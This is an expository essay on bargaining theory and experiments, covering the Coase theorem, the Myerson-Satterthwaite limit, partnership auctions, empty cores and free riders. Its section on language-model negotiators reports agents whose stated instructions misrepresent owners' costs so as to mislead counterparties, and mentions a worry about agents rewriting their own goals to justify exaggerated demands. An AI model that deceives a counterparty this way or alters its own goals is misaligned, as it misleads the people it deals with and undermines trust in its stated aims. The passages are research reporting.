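Economists have tested some of these predictions by paying people to bargain in laboratories. The best-known test of Coase's claims is Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer's *The Coase Theorem: Some Experimental Tests* (1982). In its two-person version with full information, two students sat face to face and saw a table of what each would earn from several possible outcomes. A coin toss made one of them the controller, who could choose an outcome alone if the two didn't agree. The controller could take about $12 and leave the other with nothing. Another outcome paid the pair $14 in total, and they could divide the money however they liked by signing an agreement that the experimenters would enforce.

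Nearly all the pairs chose the outcome with the highest total payoff, as Coase's efficiency claim predicts. But they often split the $14 equally, which left the controller with $7 when he or she could have taken $12 without the other student's consent. Nash's solution would have given the controller $13 and the other student $1.

A coin toss may have seemed a poor reason to take so much more than the other person. In a 1985 follow-up, Hoffman and Spitzer had some pairs play a simple game for the controller's position and told the winners that they had earned the right. These controllers were much more likely to insist on a larger share. So a default right can affect a bargain more through what both sides think its holder deserves than through what it allows the holder to do.

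Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan found something similar in 1982 in experiments on Nash's conditions. Two players divided 100 lottery tickets, each giving its holder a 1 percent chance of winning a prize. One player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5. Nash's solution is 50 tickets each, because the size of a prize changes only the scale of a player's utility, which doesn't affect the solution. But when both players knew both prizes, many pairs gave about 80 tickets to the player with the $5 prize, so that each could expect $4.

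*On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (2020) reports that people's agreements supported efficiency, symmetry and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but not scale invariance. A significant fraction of the agreements also violated individual rationality, as Hoffman and Spitzer's controllers had. Theory is better at predicting that people will find the whole surplus than how they will divide it.

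Bargaining theory is also a poor guide to when bargainers will agree. In Rubinstein's model, they accept the first offer. Roth, Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker studied the timing of agreements in *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), using games in which players divided lottery tickets. The players sat at separate computers, didn't know who their partners were, and could send offers and messages freely until a fixed deadline several minutes away. Many agreements came in the last seconds. Changing the prizes, or what players knew about them, affected how the tickets were divided, but agreements still clustered near the deadline.

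Lawsuits follow the same pattern. In one sample of cases that Williams studied in 1983, 70 percent settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13 percent settled on the day of the trial. Players in a laboratory game lose almost nothing by delaying until the deadline, so each can wait for the other to give way. Some pairs wait too long and end with no deal, although both players know that one was available.

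Moving the deadline closer doesn't seem to make people more accommodating. In *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, Karagözoğlu and Kocher (2019) gave people different amounts of time to bargain in a setting that suggested a split of two thirds to one third. First proposals, concessions and settlements were very similar regardless of the time limit. But the more the first proposals conflicted, the more strongly time pressure affected how often talks failed.

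Removing the exact deadline might help. Chessa and colleagues did this, though for other reasons, by telling groups of four that bargaining could stop at any moment between 300 and 360 seconds, so nobody could plan to concede in the final second. In half of the groups, players stated how much they wanted for joining any partnership, and the first partnership formed after about 80 to 98 seconds on average. In the other half, players proposed a partnership and a division together, and the first partnership took about 155 seconds.

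The 344 students in these looser sessions could revise their demands or offers at any time. Chessa and colleagues compared them with 176 students who had used strict procedures. Under some of these, each player had one chance to make a demand. Under others, a player whose offer was refused had to leave with only what they could earn alone. In one game, four players could earn 100 units together, but no three could earn more than 60. In another, all four could earn 200, and three could earn 160 without the fourth.

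| How players bargained | All four agreed, 100-unit game | All four agreed, 200-unit game |
|---|---|---|
| Demands, strict | 23 of 48 groups | 6 of 48 |
| Demands, looser, no chat | 38 of 44 | 21 of 44 |
| Demands, looser, with chat | 34 of 42 | 26 of 42 |
| Offers, strict | 25 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Offers, looser, no chat | 34 of 44 | 23 of 44 |
| Offers, looser, with chat | 39 of 42 | 31 of 42 |

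In theory, all four should have agreed every time under the strict procedures. Chessa and colleagues attribute the better results of the looser ones mainly to players' freedom to keep adjusting their demands and offers. This is good evidence that a rigid procedure can cause the failures it is supposed to prevent. But these procedures were unusually strict, and one that let players try again might have done as well as free bargaining. Even under the looser procedures, between 2 and 5 percent of groups that made demands formed no partnership at all, as did 12 to 13 percent of those that made offers. Players who could chat also split the money equally more often, much like the students who bargained face to face in Hoffman and Spitzer's experiment.

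Mabsout and Radmard (2020), in *Experimenting with the Coase theorem*, describe the 1980s as a run of laboratory successes for the theorem. They treat a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler as the outlier. In that experiment, buyers and sellers bargained face to face, with no time limit, over ordinary goods such as chocolate bars, and traded less than the theorem seemed to predict. Kahneman and colleagues attributed the shortfall to the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more once they own it.

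Mabsout and Radmard reply that the result may still have been Pareto efficient, given what the chocolate bars were worth to their new owners. This defence preserves the efficiency claim but makes it harder to test. Hoffman and Spitzer had printed every payoff in a table, so they could see whether a pair had missed a good deal, but nobody could look up what a chocolate bar was worth to the person holding it.

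## When each side hides what it wants

As with the chocolate bars, people in most real bargains know only their own values, and this gives both sides a reason to lie.

Suppose Ann would sell her cart for anything above £40. She knows only that its value to Bob is equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £100. If she asks for £40, he will buy it whenever he values it more than she does, but she will gain nothing. If she asks for more, she will gain more from a sale but be less likely to make one.

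| Ann asks for | Chance that Bob accepts | Her gain if he does | Her expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| £40 | 60% | £0 | £0 |
| £50 | 50% | £10 | £5 |
| £60 | 40% | £20 | £8 |
| £70 | 30% | £30 | £9 |
| £80 | 20% | £40 | £8 |

She does best to ask for £70 and insist that she can't go lower. If Bob values the cart at £60, he walks away, and they lose a deal worth £20. When Bob makes the offer, he has the same reason to understate what the cart is worth to him. *The Invisible Hand and Externalities* (Maskin, 1994) gives the example of an apple-grower who wants a neighbour to keep more bees. If the grower offered exactly what the extra pollination was worth to him, every worthwhile deal would go through, but he would gain nothing. So he offers a little less, and sometimes a worthwhile deal fails because the beekeeper's costs are between his offer and the true benefit.

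Ann and Bob might do better by haggling or using a cleverer procedure than a single offer. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite worked out how much better Ann and Bob could do.

### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object. Each person knows their own value for the object and treats the other's as an independent random draw from a known range, in which every value is possible. The two ranges overlap, so neither person can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. Neither is averse to risk, and both will lie if they benefit from it.

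Under these conditions, no procedure can be efficient, voluntary and self-financing all at once. A procedure is efficient if the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. It is voluntary if each person, knowing their own value, expects to do at least as well by taking part as by staying out. It is self-financing if no outsider has to add money.

The theorem covers every possible procedure, including a week of unstructured haggling. Myerson and Satterthwaite used the revelation principle to deal with them all together. Under any procedure, Ann and Bob each have a best strategy for every value they might place on the cart. They could instead report their values privately to a computer that carries out those strategies for them. The outcome would be the same, and neither could gain by lying, since a profitable lie would mean that their original strategy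 wasn't the best one. So if no procedure with honest reports is efficient, no procedure is efficient.

The rest of the proof is a calculation of what it costs to keep people honest. Suppose Ann's value, like Bob's, is equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £100, and that every worthwhile sale goes through. If the cart is worth £40 to Ann, she sells it 60 percent of the time, because that is how often Bob values it more than she does. If she claimed it was worth £41, she would get what a genuine £41 seller gets, plus an extra £1 on each sale, because she gives up £1 less. A £41 seller sells 59 percent of the time, so by lying Ann would gain about 59p more on average than a genuine £41 seller. To have no reason to lie, she must gain at least that much by being honest. In the same way, an honest £41 seller must expect about 58p more than a £42 seller, and so on up to £100. A £100 seller never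 sells, but must not lose by taking part.

These steps add up to about £18 for a £40 seller. The average over all possible sellers is £16.67, and the same reasoning gives £16.67 for the buyer. For both to be honest, they must therefore expect £33.33 between them. But if all the worthwhile sales go through, the average gain is only £16.67, or 1/6 of the range, so somebody else would have to provide the other £16.67.

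Myerson and Satterthwaite also found the best result that a voluntary, self-financing procedure can achieve in this example. Ann sells the cart only if Bob values it at least £25 (1/4 of the range) more than she does. The average gain is then £14.06 (9/64 of the range), about 84 percent of the gain under full efficiency.

A game studied by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson can produce this result. Ann and Bob each write down a price, and if Bob's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, Ann writes £25 plus two thirds of her value, and Bob writes £8.33 plus two thirds of his. If the cart is worth £40 to her and £60 to him, she writes £51.67, he writes £48.33, and they don't trade. If it is worth £70 to him instead, he writes £55 and they trade at £53.33.

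| Procedure | Worthwhile sales completed | Average gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full efficiency (impossible here) | 100% | £16.67 | 100% |
| Best voluntary, self-financing procedure | 56% | £14.06 | 84% |
| Ann makes one final offer | 50% | £12.50 | 75% |

Even the best procedure loses 44 percent of the worthwhile sales. The loss in value is much smaller because the lost sales are the ones that would have benefited the buyer and seller least.

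The theorem doesn't apply to every deal. If everyone knows that the cart is worth less than £50 to Ann and more than £50 to Bob, they can always trade at £50. Myerson and Satterthwaite give another exception, where an object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer. A fixed price of 2 then allows every worthwhile sale, but even a small chance of values in between would make full efficiency impossible again. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that the result also depends on how people value money. If people are averse enough to risk, or their wealth affects their choices enough, two traders can reach an efficient deal despite their secrets. They find that realistic levels of risk aversion can be enough.

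### What rules can and can't fix

The theorem shows that clear rights and costless talk do not guarantee efficient deals. Ann and Bob could talk for as long as they like at no cost and still miss sales that would benefit them both, because talking gives neither of them a reason to be honest. The Coase theorem avoids this problem only if costless bargaining includes full information.

But the theorem applies equally to any procedure that might replace free bargaining. Turn-taking, a mediator or an official exchange can't raise the average gain above £14.06 if people may stay out and nobody adds money. Nor can software that compares two secret price limits and reveals only whether they overlap, because people will give it false limits. So a failed negotiation doesn't by itself show that Ann and Bob needed more rules. An authority can raise the average gain above £14.06 only by adding money,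 making people take part, or changing who owns what at the start.

An outsider would have to give each pair a subsidy averaging at least £16.67 to save sales worth an average of £2.60. Ann and Bob receive the subsidy, so it isn't wasted, but someone has to raise the money.

Compulsion is a cheaper remedy, and Farrell (1987) argued in *Information and the Coase Theorem* that a government could use it to restore efficiency where private bargaining fails. As Maskin recounts, the government could impose a scheme designed by the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, though one side might end up worse off than with no agreement.

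In the cart example, Ann and Bob would have to cover the £16.67 themselves. If they share it equally, each effectively pays an entry fee of £8.33. A seller who values the cart at £40 still expects to gain almost £10. But one who values it above about £59 expects to lose, because she seldom sells and owes the fee whether or not she does, so she would stay out if she could.

Ann and Bob might accept this compulsion if they could choose it before learning their own values, when each expects to gain £8.33 from the compulsory scheme and only £7.03 from the best voluntary one. Similarly, Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, find that everyone would vote for their proposed system of payments for regulating externalities before receiving their private information, but that conflicts of interest can appear afterwards. This supports Ngo's view that bargainers should agree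 on rules in advance, as long as something holds them to the agreement, since Ann will want to back out if she later learns that the cart is worth £80 to her.

Maskin objected that Farrell had misidentified the cause of the inefficiency. He attributed it to the apple-grower's power over the price, which would make trade in ordinary goods inefficient too. With many traders on each side, nobody can change the price much by lying, so private information does less harm, though large groups have other problems.

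### Sharing ownership from the start

Suppose Ann and Bob each own half of the cart, and one will buy the other out. Ann doesn't know whether she will be the buyer or the seller. If she exaggerates the cart's value, she may get a better price for her half, but she may instead overpay for Bob's. The possible gain and loss offset each other, so it costs less to keep her honest.

In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) proved that equal partners can always give the whole asset to whoever values it most, without compulsion or a subsidy, if their values are independent draws from the same distribution. This is impossible if one person owns everything. For ownership splits in between, whether it is possible depends on the shares and the distribution. With two partners whose values are equally likely to be anywhere in the same range, it is possible as long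 as the larger share is no more than about 79 percent.

Equal partners can use a sealed-bid auction in which the higher bidder takes the cart and pays that bid to the other. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £100, each partner does best to bid a third of their value. If Ann values the cart at £40 and Bob values it at £60, she bids £13.33 and he bids £20, so he gets the cart and pays her £20. When Ann owned the whole cart, even the best voluntary procedure would not have led to this sale. In the auction, the partner with the higher value always wins, and before the bidding each partner expects to gain at least £4, whatever their value.

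Many real partnerships use a different rule, in which one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price. Cramton and colleagues note that this can give the asset to the partner who values it less, because the first partner usually won't name their true value. This happens when the second partner's value falls between the stated price and the first partner's value.

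They also criticize lotteries. When the American telecommunications regulator planned to give out mobile-phone licences at random, each applicant had in effect an equal share of a licence. The draw would have made one applicant the sole owner, and sole ownership makes efficient resale impossible. The applicants would have done better to pool their chances and bid among themselves. The same argument applies to Ann and Bob if they toss a coin for a cart and trade afterwards.

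In November 2025 a Delaware judge ordered a similar auction for a separated couple who both wanted their goldendoodle, Tucker. The winner would get the dog and the loser the money. Dale, Ellermeyer and Schwartz (2026), in *Two Questions When Solving Coasean Disputes Between Parties with Private Information*, use the case to show where such auctions fall short. Sharing Tucker might have been better for the couple, just as working on different days might have been best for Coase's doctor and confectioner. Dale and colleagues know of no procedure that is certain to find the best split, compensates whoever gives something up, and needs no subsidy.

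These results show that the starting rights affect more than who pays whom. Changing those rights can be harder than changing a procedure, since Ann won't want to give Bob half of her cart. But business partners, heirs and couples often own things jointly already, and they can agree on how to separate while they are still on good terms.

### People are more honest than the theory assumes

The theorem assumes that people lie whenever it pays, and in experiments many don't. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) let a buyer and a seller with private values talk before playing the game in which each submits a price. People who could talk did better than the theoretical maximum, especially if they talked face to face. They agreed on a single price that reflected both values, and both submitted it. For example, Ann might reveal a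 value of £40 and Bob a value of £60, and both could submit £50.

In *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining*, McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman compared face-to-face talk, written messages and silence in a game of the same kind to find out how communication helps people do better than economic theory predicts. As the title suggests, they looked at whether one person's openness prompts the other's. If it does, that would explain why free talk can beat the limit. The extra deals depend on neither person lying, though either could still gain from a well-chosen lie.

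McKelvey and Page (2000), in *An experimental study of the effect of private information in the Coase theorem*, compared two-person bargaining with and without private information and got a less encouraging result. With private information, outcomes were significantly less efficient and depended more on who held the rights at the start, and many negotiations broke down. McKelvey and Page rejected the Coase theorem for this case in favour of a generalized version of Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. Their result is compatible with that of Valley and colleagues, who compared their outcomes with what theory predicts for people with private information, whereas McKelvey and Page compared theirs with what people achieve without it. Conversation may recover some of the lost deals but still leave people worse off than if neither side had private information.

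Private information on one side can be enough to cause breakdowns, which would explain why the pairs in Camerer, Nave and Smith's ten-second games disagreed more often over small sums. Suppose the sum is either $2 or $6, only one player knows which, and both expect to split it equally. When it is $6, the informed player could claim it is $2, hand over $1 and keep $5, instead of the $3 they would get by being honest. The other player can discourage this by sometimes refusing to settle when told the sum is small. If those talks fail at least 40 percent of the time, lying earns no more than $3 on average. But players who truthfully report $2 also lose some deals.

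Camerer and colleagues found that when players agreed on how to split a small sum, they usually split it equally. They also trained a program to predict disagreements from the players' early moves. Its predictions were about as accurate as those based on the size of the sum, which suggests that early moves in free bargaining can help predict disagreement well before the deadline.

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually can't see what each side would have accepted. In *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (2021), Bradley Larsen estimated the range of values on each side from bids, reserve prices and offers at wholesale used-car auctions in the United States. At these auctions, the seller and the top bidder can haggle through the auction house when the top bid is below the seller's secret reserve price. Larsen concluded that some of these talks failed even though the buyer valued the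 car more than the seller did. The traders were professionals following well-established rules, so inexperience and disorder are unlikely explanations.

### How language models handle secrets

Researchers have started to run similar tests on language models. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts, mostly against copies of themselves. The buyer was told whether demand for its product would be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The seller was told only that the two were equally likely. They took turns proposing a quantity and a payment for up to ten rounds, and could send messages with their proposals. In most of the tests, delay reduced the value of a deal to each side.

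| | Language models | Theoretical benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reached agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Rounds needed | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of possible gains, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of possible gains, counting delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

Of the four failures, these negotiations showed waste but very little impasse. More capable models got more out of their contracts but took longer to agree. Despite instructions to refuse loss-making contracts, the least capable group accepted them in 19.2 percent of negotiations, while the most capable group never did.

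Some of the delay came from how the models dealt with the buyer's hidden demand. In theory, a seller who moves first should open with an offer that only a high-demand buyer will accept, so that the reply reveals the buyer's demand. Instead, the models opened by proposing about 60 units, the average of the two cases. As expected in theory, high-demand buyers sometimes posed as low-demand ones, but they didn't do so more often when it should have earned them more.

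When Liang and Xu removed the messages and allowed only numbers, agreement fell to 96.4 percent and the share of gains to 92.8 percent. So talk helped these models a little, as it had helped people. But the experiment doesn't test Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit, because only the buyer had a secret and a profitable deal always existed.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do well once they know what the other side wants, as they should if secrecy were the only obstacle. They simulated a car purchase with ten terms, including price, colour and warranty. In some trials they gave one or both agents a ranked summary of the other's priorities. They scored each agent's result from 0, the point where it would walk away, to 1, its ideal contract.

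| Who knows the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer and hurt the seller. The model, Qwen3-235B, understood the information, and its written reasoning often listed the other side's priorities correctly. But sellers used this knowledge mainly to give buyers what they wanted, without asking for enough in return. When a seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, for example, the final price was hardly any higher. The price depended much more on the first figure either agent mentioned than on how much each cared about price.

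Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to plan a trade before every offer, naming something to give and something to ask for. This didn't make the contracts any more efficient. Among agents who knew each other's priorities, the share of failed talks rose from 13 to 20 percent. Each plan could look sensible by itself and still clash with the other agent's. This is a small piece of evidence that more structure won't fix poor bargaining, though a better template might work better.

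People hide their priorities because they expect the other side to exploit them, but these sellers barely did, so revealing priorities carried little risk. When both agents knew each other's priorities, the contracts were closer to efficient and the combined score rose from 1.096 to 1.148. But owners will want agents that can exploit what they learn, and revealing priorities will become riskier as developers provide such agents.

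In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used TERMS-Bench, the testing framework that separates possible deals from impossible ones, to run 13 models through 1,800 price negotiations each. The other side was a program with a hidden price limit, urgency and attitude, so the researchers could calculate the best possible play. Every model except the old GPT-4o-mini closed more than 90 percent of the possible deals, and the models almost never agreed to a deal that couldn't suit both sides. Their weakness was their share of the available gain, which ranged from 52 percent for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 69 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

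Zhang and colleagues also gave some models the correct probabilities for the other side's hidden traits. This closed only 1 percent of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the best possible play, and 18 percent for Grok 4.20. Telling them the actual traits closed most or all of the rest. These two models seem to have trouble acting on uncertain information, so they might gain a lot from a partner that could prove its claims. But all 13 models earned less when the other side's messages reflected its real attitude than when they revealed little, apparently because friendly messages led the models to concede too much and threatening ones disrupted their play.

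### If agents could prove what they want

The theorem depends on people being able to lie about their values. If Ann and Bob could both prove theirs, they would be bargaining with known values, which leads to better results both in theory and in experiments.

Even people who can prove their values may not want to. If Ann proves that the cart is worth only £40 to her, and Bob can make a final offer, he will offer £41. But staying silent may not protect her either. A seller with the highest possible value, say £100, would happily prove it to justify a high price. Bob will then assume that a silent seller values the cart at less than £100, so a £99 seller will want to prove her value too, and so on down, until nearly every seller reveals her value. This reasoning fails if some sellers have no way of proving their values, because Bob then can't tell whether Ann is unwilling to prove hers or unable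 to.

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) proposed a safer way to share private information. Their agents can make binding commitments that depend on one another's commitments, as programs might if they could read each other's code. Ann's agent could promise to reveal her value only if Bob's agent has committed to reveal his and to split the gain equally. If Bob's agent refuses, it learns nothing. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that under certain conditions such agents can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator, and showed how programs could implement these commitments. This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's result because the agents disclose facts that the others can check.

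When software bargains on behalf of people, it is hard to know what the proof covers. Bob could inspect the instructions Ann gave her agent and see a minimum price of £70. This would prove what she told the agent, but the cart may be worth only £40 to her. Ngo raised a similar worry about agents that rewrite their own goals to make an exaggerated demand true.

Liang and Xu found that owners could profit from this kind of misstatement. Each agent's instructions specified how much weight to give to delay, and the other agent knew the figure. When delay harmed the owner only a little, five of the nine models did better on average as buyers if their instructions overstated the harm. When delay harmed the owner more, seven of the nine did better as sellers if their instructions understated it. An agent can therefore be open about its instructions and still help its owner mislead the other side.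 To rule this out, Ann would have to prove facts about her own situation, such as what she paid for the cart or what another buyer has offered for it.

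## More than two parties: unstable coalitions, holdouts and free riders

Ann and Bob would lose few good deals if they could prove everything they told each other, but three honest people who know everything about one another may still be unable to settle. The economists Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen showed this in 1981 with an example in which smoke from two factories, A and B, harms a laundry, C. The law allows the smoke, bargaining costs nothing, and nobody has any secrets.

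### Three firms and $40,000

If the firms make no deals, A earns $3,000 a day, B earns $8,000 and C earns $24,000, a total of $35,000. If both factories closed, C, the laundry, would earn $40,000, so it could afford to pay them to close. But any two firms can make a deal without the third.

| Who makes a deal | What they do | Joint profit | Gain over no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Merge and keep polluting | $15,000 | $4,000 |
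| A and C | C pays A to close | $31,000 | $4,000 |
| B and C | C pays B to close | $36,000 | $4,000 |
| All three | C pays both to close | $40,000 | $5,000 |

To keep every pair from leaving, a division of the $40,000 must give A and B at least $15,000 between them, A and C at least $31,000, and B and C at least $36,000. These minimums add up to $82,000 and count each firm twice, so the three firms need at least $41,000. *The empty core in the Coase theorem* (Guzzini and Palestrini, 2009) points out that they have only $40,000. The core is therefore empty, and whatever agreement the three reach, some pair can do better by leaving it.

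In *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, Coase worked out what would happen if pairs kept breaking away and always split their gain equally. The table shows two rounds, rounded to the nearest dollar.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 4,750 | 9,750 | 25,500 |
| B and C leave A out | 3,000 | 10,125 | 25,875 |
| A and C leave B out | 4,062 | 8,000 | 26,938 |
| A and B leave C out | 5,531 | 9,469 | 24,000 |
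| B and C leave A out | 3,000 | 10,734 | 25,266 |
| A and C leave B out | 4,367 | 8,000 | 26,633 |
| A and B leave C out | 5,684 | 9,316 | 24,000 |

Each new deal benefits both firms that make it but leaves the third firm with a reason to tempt one of them away. Majorities can replace one policy with another in the same way, but here nobody votes, and both firms in each deal consent to it.

The trouble disappears if the factories need the laundry's permission to pollute. Their smoke costs the laundry $16,000 and they can earn only $15,000 together, so they can't afford to buy permission. They close, the laundry earns $40,000, and no group can do better. The law therefore affects whether the firms reach the efficient outcome, even though bargaining is free and everyone is fully informed. The Coase theorem's efficiency and invariance claims both fail.

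A small change in the figures can make a stable agreement possible. Robson (2012), in *Transaction Costs can Encourage Coasean Bargaining*, supposes that A and B could earn only $12,000 by merging. The three firms then need only $39,500 to keep every pair from leaving. They could, for example, divide their $40,000 into $4,000 for A, $8,000 for B and $28,000 for C. In general, the core of a three-party bargain is empty when the pairs can gain, on average, more than two thirds of what all three would gain together. In the original example, every pair can gain four fifths.

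Robson calculates that the core is empty one time in six if all possible gains for the pairs are equally likely. Real gains are not all equally likely, and the core could be empty much more often in an industry where firms profit greatly from merging.

### Can contracts hold the three together?

Coase accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion. If the firms kept replacing deals forever, A would average about $4,333 a day, B $9,333 and C $25,333. All three would do better under the original agreement, and they could work this out in advance. He also thought it peculiar to assume that the firms could break their contracts at will. Their agreement could require A and B to pay the laundry $10,000 a day each if they reopened, and require the laundry to pay $20,000 a day to any firm it left out of a later deal. If A and B then broke the agreement in order to earn $15,000, they would together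 owe $20,000.

The averages alone would not keep the firms together, because a firm that needs money this month may take the better offer and deal with the next round later. The penalties would work better, but the firms still have to sign the contract. Until they do, some pair will prefer a contract of its own to any proposed division.

Even a binding contract between two firms could help. Suppose B and C sign first, so that B earns $10,125, C earns $25,875 and A earns $3,000. If neither B nor C can leave without the other's consent, A can no longer tempt one of them away. Closing A would still raise total profits from $39,000 to $40,000, so all three could agree to close it and share the extra $1,000. The economist Peter Bernholz showed in 1997 that binding contracts stop the endless bargaining. The firms would still compete to be in the first pair, because the one left out has little to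 bargain with.

Limits on who may deal with whom can work too. If competition law kept A and B from merging, they could earn only the $11,000 they make separately. The firms would then need $39,000 to keep every pair from leaving, and together they have $40,000.

*The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem* (Vind, 1992) defends the Coase theorem on logical grounds. If the theorem says that every stable outcome is efficient, an example with no stable outcome can't refute it. This is correct, but it does little to help the three firms predict what will happen to them.

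Coase ended by complaining about theorists who study a world without transaction costs, and some readers took him to mean that the empty core would disappear once bargaining had a cost. Aivazian and Callen answered in 2003 that costs could make the problem worse. They assumed that the cost of a deal rises faster than the number of parties, which is plausible because adding a third person to a pair raises the number of relationships to manage from one to three.

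Transaction costs make the core harder to achieve if a three-party deal costs more than one and a half times as much as a two-party deal, and easier if it costs less. Robson restores the core in the original example with costs of about $2,667 for a deal between two firms and $3,000 for a deal among all three. But this leaves the firms with $37,000, less than the $39,000 they would have shared if they had kept replacing deals at no cost.

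A bad reputation is a more useful penalty, because only firms that break agreements face it. Guzzini and Palestrini suppose that each broken agreement makes it harder for a firm to find its next partner. If this penalty is high enough, a pair will stay together until all three firms agree to something better, and the three will then stay together too. They add that this doesn't guarantee that the firms will reach the efficient deal.

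### Agents who look ahead

In the cycle of deals, each firm takes the next gain without thinking about what will follow. Kalyan Chatterjee, Bhaskar Dutta, Debraj Ray and Kunal Sengupta published a model in 1993 in which bargainers think ahead. One bargainer proposes a group and a way to divide its gain. Anyone who refuses makes the next proposal. If everyone in the group agrees, they leave the talks for good.

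Suppose the three firms bargain this way and hardly mind waiting. Whoever makes a proposal can expect to gain about $2,000, so the other firms will refuse offers far below that. A firm that teams up with one partner pays it $2,000 and keeps $2,000. Including the third firm would add only $1,000, and that firm would also want $2,000. The first proposal is therefore a two-firm deal, which ends the talks. The firms don't cycle between coalitions, but they lose the extra $1,000, and one firm gets nothing from the bargaining.

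In this model, patient bargainers are sure to include everyone, whoever proposes first, only if no smaller group would gain more per member. The three firms don't meet this condition, because a pair would gain $2,000 per firm, while all three together would gain $1,667 per firm.

The loss is permanent because nobody can reopen a deal. In 2005 Armando Gomes and Philippe Jehiel studied agents who look ahead and can keep renegotiating. Renegotiation lets a pair bring in the third firm later, but it also lets a group leave an efficient arrangement. They found that inefficiency can persist when leaving harms the others. A and B can harm the laundry in this way by reopening.

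So looking ahead doesn't guarantee an efficient result. Far-sighted agents may stop too early if deals are final, and they may not stay at the best deal if deals can always be renegotiated.

### What groups of three do

In *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining* (Shinoda and Funaki, 2025), 360 students in Tokyo bargained in groups of three. All three together could earn 120 points, and a pair could earn between 30 and 100, depending on the pair and the game. Anyone could make an offer at any time, and the whole group could see it. Nobody could accept an offer until 15 seconds after it was made, so anyone left out had time to make a better one. A deal was final once everyone in it had accepted.

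In 1,200 rounds of bargaining, few groups ran out of time. All three players agreed in 367 rounds, and they were significantly more likely to do so if the game had a core or if they could chat. Nearly every group reached a three-way agreement in the game where pairs earned least.

But some groups included everyone even when the core was empty. Shinoda and Funaki explain many of these agreements with the economist Reinhard Selten's idea that people compare an offer mainly with equal splits. Suppose Ann and Bob can earn 100 points together, Ann and Cleo 80, and Bob and Cleo 70, while all three can earn 120. If the three agree on 50 for Ann, 40 for Bob and 30 for Cleo, Ann and Bob could leave and take 55 and 45. But if the only alternative they think of is 50 each, Ann has no reason to leave, so a group can be easier to hold together when its members don't look for every possible gain.

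In *An Experimental Implementation of the Core*, Leng ran similar games with 630 students in Nanjing. All three players together could earn 150 points. Each row covers two games that differed in how much each pair could earn.

| Divisions that no pair could beat | All three agreed | Two left the third out | No deal | Share of 150 points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7–14% | 85–93% | 0–0.1% | 84–86% |
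| Exactly one | 25–43% | 57–75% | 0.1–0.3% | 84% |
| Some | 41–76% | 22–58% | 0.5–2.7% | 86–93% |
| Many | 90% | 4–6% | 4–6% | 92–93% |

When the core was empty, the players almost always made a deal, but they usually left someone out, as Chatterjee and colleagues' model predicts. In the second half of the experiment, these games took about 19 seconds on average, less than any others. Failure to reach any deal was most common when the core was large. Leaving one person out then meant having much less to divide, so all three had to agree, and they had many possible divisions to argue over.

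Groups lost fewer points by leaving someone out than the low rate of full agreement suggests. Leng reports that groups earned 74 and 76 percent of the points in the two games without a core, but the payoffs in the same appendix imply 84 and 86 percent. The higher figures are about the same as when exactly one division was stable. A core is empty only when pairs can do nearly as well as the whole group, so a group that stops at a pair usually loses little in total, though the person left out loses much more.

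Aivazian and Callen tested their argument with Susan McCracken in *Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem* (2009). They varied whether a core existed and how rights were initially assigned. Inefficient agreements and rounds with cycling were significantly more common when the core was empty, especially if rights were unclear.

Clear rights may matter less when only two people bargain. *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2016) found that property rights had a limited effect on efficiency. This fits the example of the factories and the laundry. Rights mostly determine who pays when two people bargain, but with a third person they can also determine which pairs are worth forming.

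### Staying away

In larger groups, free riders can also spoil a deal. These are people who leave others to pay for it because they will benefit whether or not they pay.

Suppose ten neighbours want a street lamp that costs £50 and is worth £30 to each of them. Those who come to a meeting always bargain perfectly, and they share the cost if the lamp is worth buying to them. One person alone won't buy it, but two will, at £25 each. A neighbour who stays at home therefore gets the light for free if at least two others attend.

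Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson analysed this kind of choice in 2000. Going to the meeting is worthwhile only if your attendance might decide whether the street gets the lamp. If all ten neighbours think alike and choose independently, attending and staying away are equally good when each attends with a probability of about 6 percent. The chance that two or more attend is then about 13 percent, so the street will probably go without the lamp, even though it would bring £300 of benefit for £50.

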